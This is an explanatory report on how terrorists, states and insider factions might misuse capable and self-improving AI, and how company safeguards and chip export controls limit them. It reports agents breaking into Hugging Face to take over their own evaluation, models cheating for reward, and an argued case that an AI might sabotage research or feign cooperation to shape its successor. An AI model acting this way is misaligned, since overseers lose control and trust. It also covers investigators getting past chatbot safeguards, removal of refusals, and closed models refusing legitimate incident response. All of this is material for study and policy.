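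*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that existing tests measure parts of the loop, but not how much a better model speeds up the development of the next one. A company could measure this by randomly giving some of its research teams a new model while others kept the old one for a few weeks, then comparing how much each group achieved. Cunningham and colleagues would like such a trial, along with figures on how much companies spend on AI researchers, human researchers and experiments. If a company repeated the trial with every release, it could see whether the gain per point was approaching 15%.

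## What changes when a hostile group holds self-improving AI

The evidence on AI that improves AI comes from companies with very large data centres, many specialists and years of unpublished results. A hostile group might have a capable model without all of these resources, and how much of the self-improvement loop it could run would depend on which ones it lacked.

### Adapting a model or improving the frontier

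A terrorist group could run a small version of the self-improvement loop, in which an agent built on an open-weight model rewrites its own software, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It could also train the model further on a few thousand examples. Work on this scale is cheap. Anthropic's agents used about $18,000 of compute in their project on supervising stronger models, and a group that can pay for foreign instructors could probably find that much. But either method would mostly make the model better at one task.

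Building a model that beats the best existing ones takes experiments on large models, because results on small ones can mislead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that training a model to reason step by step would plausibly have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but probably matters a great deal for models the size of GPT-4. A group that could run only small experiments would therefore keep some changes that fail in large models and reject others that would work.

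Martin raises the possibility that terrorists, or even one person, could use automated research to develop destructive weapons quickly and in secret. They would not need to improve the AI if the model they downloaded were already good enough, but somebody would still have to build and test whatever it designed.

### States and factions inside a developer

A rich authoritarian state has the data centres that a terrorist group lacks. If it stole the weights of a frontier model, it could run many copies as researchers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research 100 times as fast as a person. But the copies and their experiments would have to share the same chips, so a state with a tenth of the original developer's chips could run far fewer of both. The stolen weights also wouldn't include the training code,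 the data or the records of what had already failed. The state's engineers would have to reconstruct these, although the stolen model could help them. A poorer state with the same weights might be able to do little more than run and adapt them.

A faction inside a leading developer would already have the weights, code, chips and unreleased models. It might not need to build its own self-improvement loop, because the company is already building one. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that people request. According to Teige (2026), in *AI Warnings Demand Public Control*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects automated researchers to surpass the best unaided human teams during 2027 unless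 developers deliberately slow down. The forecast is contested, but if it is even roughly right, such a faction could have a full loop years before any outsider.

A faction inside an AI company would mainly struggle to hide its work from colleagues. If it diverted a tenth of the company's research chips to a private project for several months, the teams waiting for those chips would probably ask why. Changing the instructions or training data of an official project would take almost no additional compute and would be much easier to hide.

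### How fast the cost falls

Algorithmic efficiency keeps improving, so a small group may later be able to afford AI that is beyond its budget this year. Researchers disagree widely about how fast efficiency is improving.

The most cited figure for algorithmic progress is a factor of about 3 a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. An updated calculation gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, including a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about 4 a year.

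Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 times a year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k·log F + b

Here k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from families of models that Meta trained in the same way at different sizes. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so developers could reach the same score with about 6 times less compute each year (e^(0.297/0.168)). The estimate of k is the weak point because it rests on only three families. Taken separately, they give yearly reductions in compute of 4, 5 and 20 times, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50 times.

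The highest figures are for catch-up progress, or how quickly anyone can reach a capability that someone else already has. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, measured how the smallest amount of compute used to reach each of a series of capability levels fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on a stronger model's outputs and already know that the goal is achievable.

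These figures are shaky too. The rates for individual levels ranged from about 2 times a year to 30,000, and some rested on only two or three models. A critic commenting on the full version of the post suspected that two inefficient models were driving the result. Removing them lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16, so the critic withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable. Newer models may also score better because their developers trained them with the tests in mind. Overall, MIRI expected a rate of 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's post compares all these studies and gives a guess of 10 times, with an interval of 2 to 50.

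If the cost of training a model falls by the same factor every year, a hundredfold fall takes log(100) divided by log(yearly factor) years. That would cut the cost of training a model like GPT-4 from more than $100 million to about $1 million. A 2,000-fold fall would cut it to $50,000, and nearly all the West European terrorist plots in Zhang's data cost about that much or less.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Hundredfold fall | 2,000-fold fall |
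|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.9 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 times | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2.0 years | 3.3 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |

Rates this high may not last long enough to produce a 2,000-fold fall, and the money would cover only the final training run, not the staff or the failed attempts. Higher running costs can also offset the saving, because models that reason at length often need less training to reach a given score but use more compute for each answer.

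Suppose a group owned 18 H100 chips, enough to run a compressed copy of Kimi K3. At 40% of their top speed, the chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²³ operations in a year. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the group would need almost 17 years to repeat that run. With training methods from one year later, the group would need about a year if efficiency improved at MIRI's median rate, or between five and six years at the older rate of threefold a year. The group has no reason to repeat the run, because anyone can already download V3.2-Exp. Reductions in the computation needed for training matter mainly for abilities that no company has released openly.

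### Yesterday's frontier and today's

Cheaper training does not by itself help a group catch up, because the leading developers also benefit from better methods and keep buying chips. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that with a fixed amount of compute, better methods would add about 0.3 points a year. A group that learned every new method but never bought another chip would therefore fall behind by about 0.25 points a year. After four years it would be a point further behind, about the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This calculation is rough because the 0.3 figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

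Small developers may also gain less than large ones from the same invention, if Gundlach and colleagues are right about large models. In their experiments, which an Epoch AI post describes, the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less in runs 30 times as large. Better data may help small and large developers more equally, and according to the post, it probably accounts for much of the progress. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can take especially little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first, so distillation cannot take a group past the frontier.

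Whether falling behind matters depends on what the group wants to do. A model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon could still do so however much other models improved, though governments might by then have better vaccines or stricter checks on DNA orders. An older model would become less useful for hacking, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws it can exploit. For a state that wants to dominate other states, being two years behind could make the effort pointless.

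### Whether a small lead becomes decisive

Bostrom's worry about a decisive strategic advantage rests on the idea that a small lead grows if progress accelerates. Suppose that two projects follow the same path six months apart, and that research becomes ten times as fast once AI takes it over. When the second project reaches that point, still six months behind, the leader has made what would once have been five years of progress. The gap between their systems is then ten times as large as before. It keeps growing if progress continues to accelerate, but shrinks if good ideas run out and progress slows.

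Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state might turn such a lead into a "strategic monopoly" on power. Its AI might design weapons that cancel out other countries' nuclear deterrents, for example by finding their submarines or shooting down their missiles. They also describe a lesser advantage, in which the leading state could win most conflicts but would still fear nuclear retaliation.

If accelerating progress makes leads grow, a group that starts behind will fall further behind. A terrorist organisation with an older open-weight model would lose ground to every frontier developer. A state that had just stolen the best weights would start level with the leading developer, but would keep up only if it had comparable chips. The decisive-lead argument therefore applies most directly to a state with its own frontier project, or to a faction within the leading company.

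A hostile group with self-improving AI might struggle to keep a lead. In late 2025 the top ten models were within about 0.2 points of each other on Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale, which is between four and five months of progress. Knowledge spreads as employees change jobs, researchers publish, and competitors study each other's products. A secret project could prevent some of this by not releasing its model, so that nobody could distil it, but it would also have to stop its staff from leaving or talking.

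Other people's AI would provide some protection, but more against some attacks than others. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology and against infrastructure such as power grids. A pathogen can spread before anyone develops a treatment. Operators of critical equipment may leave known software flaws unrepaired for years because they cannot switch the equipment off, and a better model helps defenders only if someone can install the repairs it suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues consider frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, much easier to defend.

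The time needed to build things would limit how much a lead in AI helps in a race. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats rapid growth in technology and in industry separately from rapid growth in AI capability. If a missile defence system would normally take ten years to design and five to build, AI that made only the design ten times as fast would cut the total from 15 years to six. Rivals could watch the factories going up for most of that time. A cyberweapon needs no factory, so a brief lead in AI would be most dangerous in hacking.

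Rivals who noticed the project might also sabotage it before it succeeded. A large new data centre is visible in satellite images, but a faction working inside its employer's data centre would be much harder to find.

All of these objections are weaker if the acceleration is extreme. According to Epoch AI's post, there is about a 15% chance that software becomes 100,000 times as efficient within a year of AI taking over research. In that case, a lead of a few months could be too large for diffusion or defensive AI to offset, although the leader would still have to build physical weapons. If the speed-up were tenfold and soon faded, a rival would have a realistic chance to respond.

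### Whether the owner would stay in control

A hostile project would often find it harder to check that its AI is obedient, though a dictator has at least as much reason as anyone else to want an obedient AI. People who expect a police raid, a coup or a foreign attack have little time for testing. They can't invite outside experts to examine the model, and they may choose staff for loyalty rather than skill, as Aum Shinrikyo did. They may also have removed the model's refusals and trained it to deceive people, without knowing what else that training changed.

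Small risks of disobedience accumulate over many rounds of self-improvement. If each generation of AI had a 95% chance of remaining obedient, the chance that ten generations in a row would do so would be about 60%. If careful testing raised the chance for each generation to 99%, the chance for all ten would be about 90%. These figures assume that the generations are independent, but in practice each one helps to build and test the next. A disobedient system could hide the faults in its successors, so an early mistake might be impossible to correct later.

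Competition makes people accept larger risks. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a more than 10% chance of losing control if the alternative was losing to a rival. They also think that letting AI take over its own development at full speed, with present safeguards, would probably lead to loss of control. This is a judgement, since nobody has run such a process.

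Paul Christiano, who helped invent the use of human ratings in training language models and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He points out that models trained to get high scores sometimes cheat, and that punishing them for it sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He cites an incident where agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face and took over the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks this followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control.

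That happened at a company with a large safety staff and a strong interest in preventing it. A secret project might not learn of such an incident until its agents had attacked someone else's computers. But a secure dictatorship with no close rival could go slowly and test each generation. The danger is greater when plotters are in a hurry or a state believes someone else is about to win.

A terrorist group would probably have a weaker model and only a few chips, so losing control of it would usually do less damage. But a group that wanted the world to end could give up control on purpose, and the usual argument that owners have an interest in safety would not apply to it. In 2023 someone instructed an agent called ChaosGPT to cause harm, and it achieved nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about what a far more capable agent would do with similar instructions.

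### Whether an AI would improve itself on orders

Everything so far assumes that the AI would take part. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI able to improve itself would usually have good reasons not to, because a more capable successor could threaten it just as a more capable AI could threaten people. He writes of an AI's fears and wishes as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, and his argument does not require the system to have feelings.

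In his example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, but during training it acquires the goal of bending metal into that shape. It then trains a stronger successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster and acquires that goal instead. By the first AI's goal, the successor is a dangerous failure, because it will use up metal the first AI could have bent. Giving both systems the same reward doesn't give them the same goal. The first AI can't simply copy its goal into its successor either, because the goal is scattered over billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret. Researchers have seen goals drift this way in simple systems. In one experiment, an AI rewarded for opening chests learned to gather keys, and kept gathering them in a setting with twice as many keys as chests.

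Salib then asks whether an AI would first learn to improve AI, to recognise the danger of doing so, or to ensure that a successor keeps its goals. He expects it to recognise the danger first, since most people can follow the argument but few can advance the state of the art, and nobody knows how to guarantee a successor's goals. If so, an AI of roughly human ability would stop and wait until it could improve itself safely. Salib predicts that progress would then level off, "at least if the AIs have any say."

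An owner who orders an AI to build a more capable successor may not give it a choice. Salib accepts that people might drive AI past the human level. His argument also leaves out systems that don't understand their own goals, which people could use as tools to improve AI, and he calls this a serious danger. Current models already do a great deal of AI research when their developers ask. That doesn't refute a prediction about more independent systems, but it shows that an AI can contribute to self-improvement without wanting anything from it. If an AI's strongest goal were to obey its owner, it would carry out an order to build a successor like any other instruction. It might warn the owner that the successor could disobey, but an owner in a hurry could ignore the warning.

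Salib suggests that an AI whose goals differ from its owner's could spoil researchers' data, insert errors into their code or produce misleading results to stop them from building a stronger AI. This could slow a hostile project down, and the owner might mistake it for ordinary failure. But an owner who became suspicious could retrain the AI or give the work to another model, and the AI would then have no influence over its successor. The AI might serve its own goals better by cooperating and trying to build them into the successor. The owner would then see a project going well and have no obvious reason to stop it.

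## Safeguards and vetted access at AI companies

Developers already train hosted models to refuse some customer requests, but nobody knows whether a future AI would refuse an order to build its own successor. Refusals are one of several safeguards against misuse, and most of the others work only while the provider runs the model on its own servers.

### The layers on a hosted model

The first layer of safeguards is the model's own refusal, which the developer trains into its weights by rewarding it for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The model can consider the whole conversation when deciding whether to refuse, but it usually can't verify who the user is or what they want, and it can't see what the same person asked from another account.

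The next safeguard is the classifier, a separate model that scores requests and answers for signs of particular dangers. The provider blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. A classifier may still block an answer that a user has talked the main model into giving, and the provider can update it without retraining the main model. Classifiers work best on narrow subjects, such as dangerous biology, and do badly when a harmful project consists of ordinary-looking pieces, like the Russian procurement manager's price enquiries.

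Monitoring across sessions covers an account's activity over days or weeks. Software flags suspicious patterns, and staff read some of the flagged conversations. This can reconnect work that a user has split up, as the weapons cell in Yemen did. The provider can also use payment details, connection data and hours of use. GIFCT (2025), an industry forum against terrorist use of the internet, notes that some terrorist activity produces no content at all, so companies have to look at signals such as financing and interactions between users. But monitoring often finds misuse only after the user has received an answer, and it doesn't cover what the user does offline or with another company's model.

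Staff can close an account they judge dangerous. But its users keep whatever they have already made, as the Yemen cell kept its toolkit, and they can return under another name.

Intelligence sharing is the only safeguard that extends to other companies. GIFCT's members have long exchanged digital fingerprints of terrorist videos, so that one platform can recognise a file that another has removed. This doesn't work for chatbot conversations, because each one is different. AI companies have to share information about a user's accounts and methods instead, or report the user to the police. Deciding when to report someone is difficult. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* mentions an attacker who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan a shooting. OpenAI did not contact the local police, although its safety team had recommended it.

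Developers combine these layers because they expect each one to fail sometimes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this "defence-in-depth". If refusals, a filter on requests and a filter on answers each missed 20% of dangerous requests, and their failures were independent, only 0.8% would get past all three. Someone who could try 300 times would still have about a 91% chance of getting at least one answer, but only about 8% if the provider closed the account after ten attempts. Monitoring and bans therefore matter even though they are slow. In practice, failures are not independent, because a cover story that convinces the model may also get past the filters.

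### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested these safeguards in spring 2026. Its staff posed as attackers and secretly used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks. GAO released the results on 18 November. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO picked the platforms from survey and web-traffic data. It randomly assigned two to the planning of a mass-casualty bombing and two to the planning of an attack on the electrical grid that would cause economic damage.

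All four platforms refused some requests, but the investigators got past the safeguards on every one and had usable information from each after less than 12 hours of testing. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, all four suggested specific locations in major American cities, and three also suggested when to attack. GAO checked the plans through its own research, site visits and outside experts, and judged them "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports mistakes in the plans, including inaccurate maps, a failure to account for physical barriers, and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event.

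The slower safeguards took effect too late. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake.

GAO acknowledged several limits to its findings. It tested only the versions available at the time, with too few trials for statistical significance. It could not rank the platforms because it tested them on different scenarios. It did not try out every instruction and did not claim that a real attack would have succeeded.

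Anthropic's most serious objection was that GAO had not compared the chatbots with an ordinary web search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. The tests are therefore good evidence that the safeguards failed, but weak evidence that the chatbots helped the investigators more than a search engine would have, because the same people might have made a plan nearly as good in 12 hours of searching, or a much worse one.

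OpenAI complained that GAO had not clearly separated ChatGPT's contribution to the plans from that of the investigators, who had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. Nobody outside the company has verified these results. The test was also an easy one, because a real attacker would change a request after it was refused.

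OpenAI found that three of ChatGPT's original responses did not meet its policies, and said that Astra refused the requests that had produced them. If those three were among the 325, more than 99% of the responses complied with OpenAI's policies, yet GAO still obtained a plan. Perhaps the three responses contained most of the plan's important content. Otherwise, that content came mostly from responses that complied, and a company can't prevent that by checking one answer at a time.

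The other companies mostly replied that their products had improved since the spring. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO did not publish its prompts and methods because others could have used them.

The investigators were unusually determined, but less persistent users have also received help. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that used two fictional teenagers and 18 scenarios. The teenagers first showed signs of mental distress, then asked about targets and weapons. Perplexity gave actionable help in every test, and Meta AI did so in 97% of them. The same user showed the warning signs and asked for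 help, so the companies did not need to link accounts to notice the signs.

### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

Tech Against Terrorism, the non-profit that tracks cases of AI-assisted terrorism, has built a test that includes a comparison with web search. For the July 2026 pilot, it collected nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to questions covering 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse it had catalogued (Tech Against Terrorism, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, 2026). *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), by the organisation's executive director, Adam Hadley, reports that 23 of the models were open-weight and four were closed. Two of the open-weight models were copies that other people had altered to remove refusals.

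The testers asked each question once, in English, with no follow-up. They used three versions of each request, stating a harmful purpose, a legitimate one or no particular purpose. They graded whether the model refused and, separately, how much its answer added to public information. For the second grade, they used software to run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could have found in a comparable time.

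The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content anyway, so counting opening refusals would have overstated their safety. About a third of all answers gave usable help beyond what a web search provides. That average includes two altered models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If each model faced the same number of questions, the other 25 gave such help at least about 28% of the time, even assuming that every answer from the altered two did.

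An open-weight model can refuse about as reliably as a closed one until somebody alters it. The closed model Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese company MiniMax's model close behind. The two altered models and two from the French company Mistral ranked lowest.

Refusals also varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. The low figure for edged weapons may not matter much, since an attacker needs little help to use a knife, but that reasoning does not apply to chemical weapons. According to Hadley, models also complied with about two-thirds of requests about keeping an operation secret or having AI agents plan it.

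When the testers replaced a harmful stated purpose with a legitimate one and left the technical content unchanged, the models' compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Some of that increase is desirable, because researchers and police officers need answers that a terrorist should not get, but the models had no way to check who was asking.

Hadley considers all these figures lower bounds, because a real user can rephrase a question or keep talking. That is reasonable for refusals but less clear for uplift, because the graders compared texts and did not observe anyone trying to act on them. In biology, chatbots have helped novices much more in written tests than in the laboratory. Tech Against Terrorism also has an interest in the subject because it offers to help developers with this kind of testing, although it paid for the pilot itself.

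The second edition, released in October, was much larger, with 162 models and 627 questions, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. Tech Against Terrorism ranked 134 of the models, and only two passed, both from Anthropic. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. About three in five failed, so roughly 50 apparently neither passed nor failed.

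The October results show the effect of altering a model more clearly. Standard models answered an average of 1.9% of questions when the user said they planned to commit a terrorist attack, and 16.9% when the user claimed a legitimate purpose, according to ČT24's *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026). The 13 altered models averaged between 87% and 92%. Meta's small Llama 3.1 model scored 97 out of 100 before someone removed its refusals and about 3 afterwards. The July and October averages do not show a trend, because Tech Against Terrorism changed both the models and the questions.

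Altered models are easy to find. In late September, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. A self-described Nazi was selling access to one altered model for $14.88, a price that refers to neo-Nazi number codes. Apart from that chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that extremists were using the models it tested. Many altered models are also too small to be very capable. An 8-billion-parameter model that answers everything may be less useful to an attacker than a frontier model that answers a third of the time. Hadley wants developers to test whether others can remove a model's refusals before releasing the model, but he does not want to ban open weights.

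### Identity checks and tiered access

A company can make it harder for users to lie about their purpose by checking who they are. Under tiered access, only vetted users get the most dangerous capabilities, while everyone else gets a weaker model or one that refuses more requests. Vetting may involve a government identity document, proof of employment, or a contract that makes an organisation responsible for its staff. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government ID before using some of its advanced models in their own software.

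Companies also exclude customers by country and ownership. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its country restrictions to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned by firms based in unsupported countries such as China. Before then, a Chinese company could have signed up through a subsidiary in Singapore. The change did not stop resellers with false identities from later sending Claude millions of requests. It also does not affect misuse by officials of other governments, such as the Emiratis who apparently used Claude to prepare testimony for the United Nations.

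OpenAI applied tiered access to hacking capabilities when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber capability. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI initially limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described plans to widen access and loosen the cyber restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic follows the same principle by offering Claude Mythos to vetted organisations and Fable to general customers, a split already in place for the 5.1 versions.

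Identity checks reveal little about intent. Livelsberger, the Las Vegas attacker, was a serving American soldier and could presumably have passed one. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that it moderates accounts differently and considers paid accounts in the United States less risky than free or foreign ones. Even if that is true on average, a domestic attacker with a credit card would get the lighter treatment. Against such a person, an identity check mainly helps by leaving a name for the police to find, which deters only people who expect to survive or who fear that someone will stop them in time.

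Vetting works better for capabilities that few people need. A company can examine a thousand applications from security firms and laboratories far more carefully than it can examine hundreds of millions of chatbot users. But each approved account is then worth stealing. If a thousand organisations had access and each had a 1% chance a year of losing control of an account, about ten would lose one every year, so the company would still have to monitor its vetted customers.

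### Costs to researchers and privacy

Safeguards can stop defenders as well as attackers. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face turned to advanced closed models for help investigating. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that the models treated the work as an attack and refused. The investigators then switched to Chinese open-weight models. Jernite concludes that a model without refusals is not necessarily harmful, since refusals also block useful work. Tech Against Terrorism wants public repositories to ban models without refusals, but a ban would have made this kind of work harder.

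A vetted tier would help a company like Hugging Face if it had enrolled before the emergency. It would do less for a volunteer who maintains widely used software alone, or for a small hospital with no security staff. Companies that judge applicants by their institutions will tend to favour large organisations in rich countries over students, independent researchers and scientists at poorer universities. Some of these people will instead use open-weight models, which have no provider to notice a real attack. A company could reduce the damage by answering applications quickly, explaining rejections and allowing appeals.

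Monitoring intrudes on the privacy even of users whose requests are never refused. Users tell chatbots about illnesses, legal troubles and political opinions, and software that looks for terrorists has to process all of it. Most of the people it flags will be innocent. If a service had 500 million users and its monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would flag 500,000 innocent people. Staff would then have to read their private conversations to clear them. If the company reported people to the police on weak evidence, officers might question a novelist or a terrorism researcher.

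Collecting identity documents creates a further risk, because they can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the ID photographs of about 70,000 users. A leak that connected real names to conversations would be much worse, especially for a journalist or dissident whose own government might obtain it. Companies can limit this danger by asking for documents only when a user wants an unusually dangerous capability, and by deleting them after the check. Ordinary users could then remain fairly anonymous, but so could terrorists seeking help with conventional attacks, which rarely require the restricted capabilities.

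### What company safety frameworks promise

Developers' safety frameworks also concentrate on the rarer and more destructive threats. In these published policies, companies describe dangerous levels of capability and commit to particular safeguards if a model reaches them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical". Anthropic has CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and Google DeepMind has thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

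Companies deal with other terrorism mainly in their usage policies, which forbid customers to plan or promote it. Such a policy gives the company grounds to close an account, but does not commit it to measure how well a model could help with a bombing, or to delay a release if the result is bad. Using AI to design a pathogen falls under both kinds of policy, while using it to plan a car bombing usually falls under the usage policy alone. The capability thresholds do not cover terrorist financing either. Blazakis (2026), in *AI-Age Terrorist Financing*, warns that AI could write personalised fundraising appeals for terrorist groups and help them hide the proceeds.

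GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, argues that AI companies underrepresent terrorist exploitation in their risk assessments. Hadley makes the same complaint about governments. American officials test models before release under agreements that cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but he sees no plan to measure systematically how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. He thinks speculative catastrophes are drawing money and attention away from attacks that are already killing people.

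The companies have a reason for the difference. OpenAI's framework is meant for "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker links AI to more than 70 deaths in total, without showing that AI caused them. Holding back a model used by hundreds of millions of people would be a disproportionate response to a small improvement in car bombs. But a threshold based on a single catastrophe leaves out harm that accumulates, such as the extra deaths if AI made a group's many bombs slightly more reliable.

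A company could test for terrorist misuse without treating it as a reason to stop a release. Hadley told CBS News that his organisation could run its benchmark for $500. A developer could publish its results with each new model, including how often the model helped users who openly declared a violent purpose, and commit to fixing the worst failures first. Anthropic's results suggest that a model can do well on this test even if the company's framework has no terrorism threshold. But without a public commitment, customers may not find out when a later model does worse.

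## Controls on chips, weights and physical materials

Attackers can lie to an AI company about who they are and what they want, but they still need things that governments and developers can restrict, such as the chips that run a model, a copy of its weights, or the DNA for a pathogen.

### Export controls on chips

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, so the US government can require a licence before anyone sends them to certain countries or customers. The requirement also covers resale abroad. Before November 2026 it applied to shipments to about 40 countries, and to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China or another restricted country, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The restricted countries include Russia, Iran and North Korea.

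US policy on chip exports to China has changed direction more than once. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for some chips. The rule capped a chip's shipments to China and Macau at half of its sales for use in the United States, and required buyers to prevent unauthorised remote use. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200, the best chip it could license to China.

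Congress may soon tighten the limits. On 3 December its leaders finished clearing three chip bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*. One would block sales of the next, more powerful generation of chips to China for at least 18 months, although Lau and colleagues describe a draft with a permanent ban. Another would restrict chipmaking machines, and the third would require a way to track chips sent abroad.

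Smugglers evade the controls by having a company in a permitted country buy the chips and pass them on. The research centre CSET says in *Tracking AI Chips* that this indisputably happens, but that nobody knows how many chips are involved. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in the quantity being small, calls it insignificant. The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, which says it complies with export law. US prosecutors are investigating it, and on 23 November the Commerce Department put it and six other Southeast Asian companies on a trade blacklist.

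### Rented chips and identity checks

A Chinese developer that can rent chips in Malaysia does not need to smuggle them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row*).

On 16 November BIS issued a rule against this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from restricted countries. They have to find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre will not or cannot say, BIS will presume that the supplier knew. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia,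 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling.

A customer could still hide its owners behind a shell company or rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, so somebody has to check that a customer uses the chips only for that. BIS also has firmer authority over shipments of chips than over rentals. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has passed the House, would let BIS license remote access directly.

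Because of its threshold, the rule matters to states but hardly affects terrorist groups. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A group would need 18 H100s, or about 2% of that, to run a compressed copy of Kimi K3, and a smaller model can run on a good home computer. The limit even allows some serious training. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s could repeat DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp training run in about five months, and better algorithms will keep shortening that time. But a state that wants to build frontier models and run millions of copies needs far more chips than it can rent under the limit.

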